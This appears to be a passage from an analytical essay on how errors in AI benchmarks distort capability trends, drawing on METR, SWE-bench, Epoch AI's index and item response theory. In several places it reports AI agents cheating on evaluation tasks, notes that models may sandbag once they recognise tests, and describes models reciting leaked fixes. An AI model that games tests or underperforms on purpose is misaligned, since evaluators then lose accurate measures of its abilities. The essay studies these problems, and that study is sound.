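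METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a sensible way to judge the risk from one model, but evaluators who choose a value because it fits the trend can't use it as evidence about the trend. A better solution is to fix the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, which directly measures how many the model can solve.

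Changes in how often models cheat can also create false gains or losses. If the model in the example could honestly have solved half of the tasks on which it cheated, its true success rate is 60%. A successor with the same ability that never cheats scores 60% under every rule. The record shows a gain of 10 points if cheating counts as failure and a loss of 10 points if it counts as success. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat, so an evaluator who rewrites the instructions could cause a break in the record.

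Cheating rates now vary widely between developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios designed to tempt them to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These rates can't be used to correct a capability score, because Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than METR does and includes acts such as deleting a file that another team needs. But they suggest that the choice of scoring rule now matters much more for some companies' models than for others'.

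### Tests that reject correct work

A scoring rule can also produce the wrong score for a model that behaves honestly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug description and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI helped select the problems in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates to remove unfair ones.

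Many unfair problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, one problem's tests cover three bugs, though its description mentions only one of them.

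About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time, 80.9%, would mean that a model had solved 97% of the sound problems. But models passed some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

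Leaked information probably explains some of these successes. In one case, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or exact details of problem descriptions. Here the leak pushes the score up on the same problem where the faulty test pushes it down. The score is the same whether GPT-5.2 could have fixed the bug anyway or only recited the fix. It deserved the point only in the first case, because the leak then merely cancelled the fault in the test.

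OpenAI's audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it could find only some kinds of fault. Tests lax enough to pass a wrong solution would rarely show up among those problems. Correcting just the faults found by such an audit can only raise scores. Similarly, the first American temperature record corrected documented changes and left a bias in the other direction.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers also chose tests that let incomplete work pass as the main fault more often, for 9.4% of the benchmark compared with 4.1% for the agents.

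OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best score reached 80.3%. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken ones. A benchmark can therefore have many overly strict tests and still give too high a score.

Strict tests lower scores and lax tests raise them, but their effects on the trend also differ from what those directions suggest. In the following table, a tenth of the questions are faulty. Strict tests reject every answer to those questions, and lax tests accept every answer.

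| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Score with strict tests | 9% | 45% | 81% |
| Error on the logit scale | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Score with lax tests | 19% | 55% | 91% |
| Error on the logit scale | +0.75 | +0.20 | +0.12 |

Strict and lax tests both make progress look slower than it was. Strict tests lower every score, with the largest effect on the strong model, while lax tests raise every score, with the largest effect on the weak one.

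### Finding faulty questions from response patterns

Experts can't check every question in a benchmark of thousands. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used models' answers to decide which questions to check first. If strong models tend to fail a question and weak models tend to pass it, the answer key may well be wrong.

They start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its total score. If the total really contains everything the answers reveal about ability, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly must follow the Rasch model from educational testing:

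*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *zⱼ*)),

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *zⱼ* is the question's difficulty. A more able model then has a better chance on every question. It follows that success on any question should correlate positively with the total score, and that success on one question should never correlate negatively with success on another. Truong and colleagues compute three statistics of this kind and flag the questions that violate the rule most.

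Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. An earlier manual review had found faults in 88 of 997 questions from GSM8K, a grade-school math test, so about 9% of questions picked at random from that test would have been faulty. Removing faults can greatly change the ranking of models with similar scores. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it.

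The method can't detect a test that rejects every model's answer, because the results don't vary and there is no correlation to compute. It can also make a sound question look faulty if the question requires a different skill from the rest of the benchmark, because the models best at that skill may have low total scores.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the order of the models more directly in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*. They ranked six models by how well they did on a benchmark, asked each model every question 20 times, and flagged a question if stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. They set the threshold so that at most about 5% of sound questions would be flagged by accident. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they flagged 4% to 8% of questions, hardly more than accidental flags could explain. On GPQA, a science test, they flagged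 48% to 58%.

It is unlikely that half of GPQA is defective. On the same GSM8K questions, the share flagged was 3.8% with six models from one family and 28.1% with models from several developers, so many of the flags must come from differences in what the models are good at. Hu and colleagues found real errors among the flagged questions they inspected, but they treat a flag only as a reason to check a question. Deleting every flagged question would remove many sound ones and favour whichever models agree with the majority.

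### Human completion times

Time horizons also depend on the people whose working times define how long each task is. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian, reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

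METR explained in its January note that it leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Leaving them out shortens the measured task lengths. For example, if one person finishes in 1 hour and another in 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours. If a third gives up after 6 hours, the task would have taken that person longer than 6. Even counting the attempt as exactly 6 hours raises the mean to 2.9 hours.

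In a reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28–47%. Whether the published horizons are too low by that amount depends on whose time they should represent. They are too low if a task's length means the time needed by everyone METR would hire to try it. If it means the time needed by someone competent to finish it, and most failures came from boredom or a misread instruction, leaving out the failures is reasonable. Other conventions matter nearly as much. Using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would increase measured task lengths by about 25%, according to METR, while hiring the best engineers would reduce them.

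The trend is much less sensitive. As mentioned earlier, no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to a record that spans many doublings.

Random errors in the task lengths can distort the newest results more seriously. In March, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include many whose length METR overestimated. A model that solves them gets credit for harder work than it did, so random errors push its result upward, as they do when a developer publishes the best of several scores.

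To estimate the size of this error, a METR researcher added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The result suggests that removing the noise would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though any cut from 0% to 60% is plausible. This would roughly cancel the increase from accounting for failed human attempts for the newest models, but not for older ones, whose horizons are much shorter than the longest tasks. Making both corrections would therefore lower the measured growth slightly.

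Changing what is measured can alter the trend far more than correcting the data. METR measures the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task length at which a model is still as reliable as the human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. Part of the difference arises because the model and human success rates decline at similar slopes, so a small rise in one curve moves their crossing point a long way. METR also gives the human success rates little weight because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The faster trend is a real property of the comparison with humans, but it shouldn't be read as a correction to METR's 6.8 months.

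### How human time relates to difficulty for AI

METR's calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a smooth curve (a spline) that they constrained never to fall. They fitted one curve for all the AI models, which gave them enough data to estimate it reliably. The curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are almost equally hard for AI.

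The spline also predicted results better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting on four fifths of the groups of related tasks, predicting the results on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every group had served as a test. Switching to the spline changed horizons between 2 and 15 minutes the most, and moved some horizons outside METR's published 95% intervals.

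The study also estimated each model's ability directly, as the Rasch model does, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published plot almost exactly, and more closely than the improved time horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks but a poor one of time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, the straight line is an error only for readers who want to know time horizons.

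### Tests with too few hard tasks

As models improve, they solve nearly everything on a test, leaving only a few failures to show which model is better. On a test with 100 independent questions, two models that score 41% and 59% differ by about 0.7 on the logit scale, which is 2.5 times the standard error of the difference. Two models that score 96% and 98% also differ by about 0.7, but this is less than one standard error, so the test can no longer detect the same gap in ability.

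Faulty tasks make this worse. METR points out that if 2% of tasks were broken, models might never score above 98%, and METR would then estimate their time horizons at 99% reliability as zero.

For the 50% horizon, the problem is more often an unstable value than a low one. In METR's model, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and *β* = 1, a model should fail one-minute tasks only about once in 700 attempts. If it fails them more often, the fit has to use a smaller *β*, and a curve that declines more slowly can cross 50% at a longer time.

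A METR researcher took the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. If the test had enough tasks of 10, 20 and 40 hours, they would determine where the curve crosses 50%, and failures on very short tasks would hardly matter.

A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. Nearly all of the change came from a few research tasks that involve optimizing a program. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the model is simply good at this kind of work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the model's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and writes that it has become very hard to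 tell strong models apart.

The lack of long tasks also makes it hard to tell whether progress is accelerating. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. METR has since added much longer tasks, which should help, though Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might stop rising steadily with the time humans take on those tasks too.

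### The signs of the errors

The following table lists the errors covered so far. "Any" means the error has the same sign for performance under fixed conditions, best elicited performance and ordinary use. Except where noted, trend effects are given on the logit scale for scores and on a logarithmic scale for time horizons.

| Error | Sign | Target that gives it this sign | Change over time | Effect on the trend |
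|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions, including rewordings and translations | Raises | Any | Grows as a benchmark ages; more training text weakens it | Usually too steep |
| Test-task training | Raises | Ability beyond the kind of task tested | Not yet measured | Unknown |
| Publishing the best of several results | Raises | Any | Jumps when developers adopt the practice | One false jump |
| Entering a customized model on a leaderboard | Raises | Ordinary use | Varies by developer | False jump for that developer |
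| Reusing a private test | Raises | Any | Grows as tasks become known | Too steep |
| Excusing real failures as spurious | Raises | Any | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weak prompts or scaffolds | Lowers | Best elicited | Shrinks as evaluators improve | Too steep |
| Updating only older models' scores | Lowers newer models relative to older ones | Best elicited | Largest for the newest model | Too flat |
| Faulty hosting | Lowers | Any | Largest for the newest model | Too flat at the end |
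| Refusals | Lowers | Best elicited | Changes with safeguards | False drop when safeguards tighten |
| Fixed token budget | Lowers | Best elicited | Grows | Too flat |
| Sandbagging | Lowers | Best elicited | May grow as models recognize tests | Too flat if it grows |
| Counting cheating as success | Raises | Any | Follows the cheating rate | Too steep while cheating rises, too flat while it falls |
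| Counting cheating as failure | Lowers | Best elicited | Follows the cheating rate | Too flat while cheating rises, too steep while it falls |
| Wrong answer keys and strict tests | Lowers | Any | Grows with ability | Too flat |
| Lax checks | Raises | Any | Shrinks with ability | Too flat |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | Lowers | Horizon based on everyone who tries the task | Nearly constant | Doubling time changes by under 10% |
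| Noise in task lengths | Raises | 50% time horizon | Grows near the longest tasks | Too steep |
| Assuming a straight line from human time to difficulty | Either | Time horizon | Largest for horizons of 2 to 15 minutes | Too flat between 2 and 30 minutes |
| Too few hard tasks, in percentage scores | Hides differences | Ability on harder tasks than the test contains | Grows with ability | Too flat in percentage points |
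| Too few hard tasks, in time horizons | Either, more often raises | 50% time horizon | Grows with ability | Unstable at the end |

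## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI reports that models tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years, so a record covering a longer period has to combine several benchmarks. The scores it collected on three mathematics benchmarks show why.

| Model | Released | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath (advanced problems) |
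|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 11% | no score | no score |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | no score |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no score | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no score | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K separates the two models from early 2023 but leaves almost no room to measure later progress. The competition problems separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, but GPT-4 scores about as badly on them as a model that knows no mathematics. Because GPT-4 took both tests, its scores help show how much harder the competition problems are than GSM8K.

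### The Rosetta Stone model

Schools and examination boards have long faced the same problem with pupils who sit different exams. Their main tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. The simplest is the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions. Testers call putting two exams on one scale "linking", and they do it using people who took both exams or questions that appear in both.

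Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks. Their model predicts that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope *α* describes how quickly scores rise with capability. It is large if all the questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes models from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

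On the logit scale the equation becomes a straight line, *α*(*C* − *D*). If every slope *α* is 1, it has the same form as the equations for correcting all the breaks in a station network together. Capability *C* corresponds to the regional climate, and the negative of the test's difficulty, −*D*, corresponds to the station effect.

Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. This lets them cover more benchmarks but makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would make it count twice without adding any data.

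Ho and colleagues' dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI ran a few of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup. The other scores come from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. When a model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which favors scores that were high partly by luck.

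To fit the model, a computer sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. This takes a few seconds. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability it finds isn't built into the method.

The scores can't determine the scale's zero, because adding the same number to every *C* and every *D* leaves all the predictions unchanged. They can't determine its unit either, because doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Using a different benchmark as the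 reference changed the results very little.

The shape of the curve is also partly a choice. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead of the S-shaped curve, and it fitted the scores equally well. The two shapes imply different distances between models that score near the ends of a test, so the data don't show which distances are right.

### How an error spreads through a link

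In a small example of linking, an older model has taken only test A, a newer model only test B, and a third model both. One linking model isn't enough to estimate both the slope and the difficulty of test B, so we assume both tests have a slope of 1. By convention, test A has a difficulty of 0.

The older model scores 50% on test A, or 0 on the logit scale, so its capability is 0. The linking model scores 88% on test A, or about 2, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on test B, or about −1, so test B's difficulty must be 3. The newer model scores 73% on test B, or about 1, so its capability is 4.

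Now suppose that leaked questions raise one of the linking model's scores by 0.5 on the logit scale.

| | No leak | Leak on test A | Leak on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking model's score on A | 88% | 92% | 88% |
| Linking model's score on B | 27% | 27% | 38% |
| Linking model's capability | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Difficulty of test B | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Newer model's capability | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

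The newer model never took test A, and its own score is correct in every column. But a leak on test A makes it look 0.5 more capable than it is, because the leak makes test B look harder than it is. A leak on test B has the opposite effect. The error also carries over to every later model that takes test B, and to any further test that those models link to it. So although a leak can only raise a score, a leak on test B can lower the estimates for all later models.

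If the other models' scores have errors too, the measured distance between the older and newer models is wrong by

(linking model's error on A − older model's error on A) + (newer model's error on B − linking model's error on B).

An error that raises every model's score on a test equally cancels out, because it only makes the test look slightly easier than it is. The distortion comes from how much the error changes from one model to the next on the same test. If inflation from leaks grows by 0.2 across the models that take each test, a chain of five tests overstates progress by 1.0.

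Replacing a leaked test with a clean one doesn't remove the error the leak caused. In the middle column of the table, test B has no leaks, but the 0.5 from test A carries over to every model that takes test B. Joining benchmarks puts their scores on one scale without removing their errors. This is how Zhu's six suspect linking benchmarks could affect the price trend while hardly changing the ranking of models.

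Real records have many linking models, so an error in any one of them has less effect. More links don't help if the errors have the same sign, for example because every linking model had years of exposure to the old test and only weeks to the new one.

Some of the links are also weak. In an early version of Epoch AI's data, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. Near the ends of the range, small errors in a score become large on the logit scale. Raising a score from 1% to 2% adds 0.7, more than the leak in the example. Ho and colleagues limit this problem by fitting percentages instead of logits, so scores near 0% or 100% have little influence. Other benchmarks also help link the two.

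The newest tests cause a similar problem. Few models do well on them yet, so Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how hard these tests are. A model that scores well on one would get too much credit until later models provided better data.

Ho and colleagues also checked for inflation directly by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks whose scores large AI developers had reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had reported, using only tests from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the rate they measured. Splitting the benchmarks at random produced a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of inflation, and 19 benchmarks are too few to rule inflation out.

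### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the Rosetta Stone model to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. As of June 2026, the index used 41 benchmarks, and an AI model needed scores on at least four of them to be included. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An error in the estimated capability of either model therefore changes how much capability one point represents. If the fit overstated the gap between them by 5%, every other distance on the index would be about 5% too short.

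According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. In the data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, at 162.5. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later roughly tied it.

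The September trend line predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. The new record is at the very top of that range. Progress may have sped up again, but one value at the edge of a forecast isn't enough to show that, and the new record also comes from a newer fit.

Earlier estimates of the trend are broadly similar. In 2025, Ho and colleagues measured a rise of 0.55 units a year in the best models' capability, or about 13 points on the index's scale. They also found that the pace had nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI later dated the change to the same month, with the pace rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. An April date would be several months before the first reasoning models, so the timing depends on how the analyst divides the models. The method Ho and colleagues used also reported an acceleration 38% of the time,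 on average, in simulated data that had none.

People find hours of human work easier to picture than index points, so Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which METR has since revised. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

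Each update refits all the models together, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight, but some in its own tables are larger. An early version of the index, built on 1,123 scores, put Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget at 142.5, and the September 2026 table has it at 146.9. Kimi K2 rose from 134.9 to 140.6, while the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro moved by less than half a point. New test results and different settings may explain part of these changes. At 14 points a year, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise equals almost four months of progress, so a comparison that mixes values from two versions of the index could be seriously misleading.

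Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting by developers. It cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models.

### Does a model version stay the same?

A linking model connects two benchmarks by taking both, so its capability must be the same each time. If its capability changes between taking one test in March and the other in October, the comparison between the tests will be wrong.

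Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) state this assumption in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They treat capability as a fixed property of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because these don't change after release. They studied how quickly models lose market share to newer ones, so they needed a measure of capability that stays comparable over time. They found one published index unsuitable because its publisher rescales it whenever the benchmarks change, so they fitted an item response model to the benchmark scores, with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o set at zero.

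The assumption is sound for the weights themselves, but evaluators usually test a commercial model through an online service, which the developer can change without renaming the model. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* describes how Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and then brought it back with stricter filters, which send risky requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Its score on one test was reportedly about 10 points lower than in June. A newsletter issue titled *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* announced that Fable 5 "no longer silently degrades", which suggests that its quality had sometimes dropped without notice.

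Differences between hosts can break the assumption even when anyone can download the weights. Suppose a linking model took the old test through a good provider and the new test through a bad one, which lowered its result on the new test by 1.8 logits, about as much as GLM-4.6 lost on its worst hosts. The new test would look 1.8 logits harder than it is, which would raise the capability estimate of every later model that took it by the same amount.

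A fixed version of a model must have the same weights and settings, and be reached through a service that behaves the same way. In Epoch AI's early data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 78% of the competition problems when it could reason for up to 32,000 tokens and 36% without extended reasoning, with the same weights. That difference is also about 1.8 on the logit scale. The data do list the different reasoning settings separately.

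Commercial models are also available for only a short time. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that developers typically stop serving a version after sixteen months, and after that nobody outside the company can give it a new test. Open models are better suited to linking tests over many years, because an evaluator can keep a copy of the model and the software that runs it. But if their developers do tune them more heavily to well-known benchmarks, their scores on old tests may be too high compared with their scores on new ones, as in the middle column of the example.

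### Is capability one number?

If each model has a single value of *C*, a model that does better than another on one test should do better on all of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, and say they chose the simplest version to see whether it would give useful results.

It predicts most scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found that two numbers per model describe most of the differences in scores. One is close to general capability, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", is strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

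*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability, using the answers of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a structure with a single general ability could tell which was right 90% of the time. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Six unrelated abilities without a general one also reached 95%, but this structure was the worst at explaining how answers to different questions correlate. The best description is therefore a general ability combined with skills specific to each benchmark.

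Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The study still gives some support to using a general scale for trends. Hardy and colleagues measured how consistently larger models do better across different developers, designs and benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, raw scores reached 0.53 and the measure of general ability reached 0.97.

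Specialized skills can distort a link even when the scores are measured correctly. Suppose the linking model in the example is unusually good at programming, test A is a programming test, and test B is a test of questions about images. If the model's programming skill adds 0.5 to its score on test A, test B will look 0.5 harder than it is, just as it would if the questions on test A had leaked. Using linking models from several developers reduces this error, as long as the models don't all specialize in the same way.

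The mix of benchmarks also affects what the index measures. If most new benchmarks test programming, the index will increasingly reflect progress in programming. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show how a model's performance varies by field. For instance, a model might have a value of 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall. Few models have a value for every field, because a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two of a field's benchmarks to get one.

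Two models with the same general score can differ greatly in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task.

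## Detecting breaks by comparing benchmarks with one another

Relative homogenization finds a faulty thermometer by comparing its station's readings with those of neighbouring stations. An analyst can try the same with AI scores by treating each benchmark as a station and each successive model as a date. Because the benchmarks all measure roughly the same capability, a sudden shift in one relative to the others probably has a cause specific to that benchmark, such as leaked questions.

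### One leak and three leaks

In this example, eight models released one after another take benchmarks A, B and C. Capability rises by 0.4 per model on the logit scale, the three benchmarks have equal slopes, and there is no noise. A's questions leak before model 5's training begins, and the leak adds 0.5 to the score on A for that model and every later one.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
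|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| B | −1.7 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| C | −2.2 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A − B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A − C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B − C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model 5 looks like a breakthrough on A alone, because the score rises from 50% to 71% instead of to 60%. But A − B and A − C both jump by 0.5 at model 5 while B − C stays flat, which points to a break in A, the only benchmark in both of the differences that moved. The pairwise algorithm assigns breaks to weather stations in the same way, by counting how often each station appears in the differences that jump.

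The analyst can then raise A's first four scores by 0.5, or treat A as two benchmarks, one for the older models and one for the newer, each with its own difficulty, much as Berkeley Earth splits temperature records. Splitting avoids estimating the jump, but A no longer links the two groups of models.

Now suppose that all three benchmarks leak before model 5. Every score from then on is 0.5 too high, but A − B, A − C and B − C stay at 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 throughout, so the comparison does not detect the leak. The record shows a rise of 3.3 over the eight models, 18% more than the true rise of 2.8.

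A leak that affects only A and B is even worse. The differences A − C and B − C jump but A − B doesn't, so an analyst who counts the jumps would wrongly blame C. The analyst would then adjust C, the only clean benchmark, to agree with the two leaked ones.

Several benchmarks sometimes leak to the same model. Baidu's ERNIE model, described earlier, reproduced most of three tests on different subjects, so comparing its scores on those tests would reveal little of the inflation.

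### Which of the method's assumptions hold

Benchmarks share a general capability much as neighbouring weather stations share their weather, but less completely. Zhu found a median rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. This isn't directly comparable to the correlations of 0.8 or more that Menne and Williams found between most neighbouring American stations, because they correlated month-to-month changes, while Zhu compared overall levels across models of very different ability. Almost any two tests that strong models pass and weak models fail would agree that well. Some benchmarks would also be little use for comparison, such as a set of chess puzzles on which the ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.10 with general capability.

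A real change in AI can also make one benchmark diverge from the rest. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four metrics and found it in all but the one based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers' recent training hasn't focused on those conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate. A break test would show WeirdML shifting downward relative to the other benchmarks, even though its measurement hadn't changed.

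The method also assumes that a change affects every later reading, as a new thermometer at a weather station does. But a leak affects only the models whose developers trained on the leaked text. If two developers take turns releasing models and only one of them has A's questions in its training data, A − B alternates between 0.5 and 1.0. Its average is the same before and after any middle date, so a test for a jump doesn't detect the leak. The analyst would have to follow each developer's models separately, which leaves far fewer models in each series.

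Separate series would also help show when a bend in the record of the best available model comes from a change of leader rather than a change in measurement or a sudden speed-up across the industry. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger argues that the acceleration in Epoch AI's index that year happened only at OpenAI, whose models then overtook the others. Anthropic's models roughly doubled their pace in late 2025 and took the lead. The record is therefore partly OpenAI's series joined to Anthropic's.

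Unlike thermometers, which all report in degrees, benchmarks have different slopes. If A's slope were 1.2 and B's were 1, the difference between them would grow by 0.56 over the eight models in the example, which is more than the leak adds. A test that looks for a jump would find one somewhere in the middle of this steady growth. An analyst could estimate the slopes and divide by them, but a leak distorts the estimate. Fitting a line to A's scores in the table gives a slope of 1.24 instead of 1, because the leak makes scores rise faster with capability. After the analyst removes that slope, the difference between the averages before and after model 5 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.12, because the estimated slope includes most of the leak's effect.

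Benchmarks also need to break at different times, and they partly do. The well-known ones came out over many years, so their leaks didn't all start together. But a single new collection of web text can contain dozens of them. When a benchmark is popular enough, its questions also reach every major developer. In OpenAI's checks, SWE-bench Verified had leaked to three developers, so comparing those developers with one another wouldn't have exposed the leak either.

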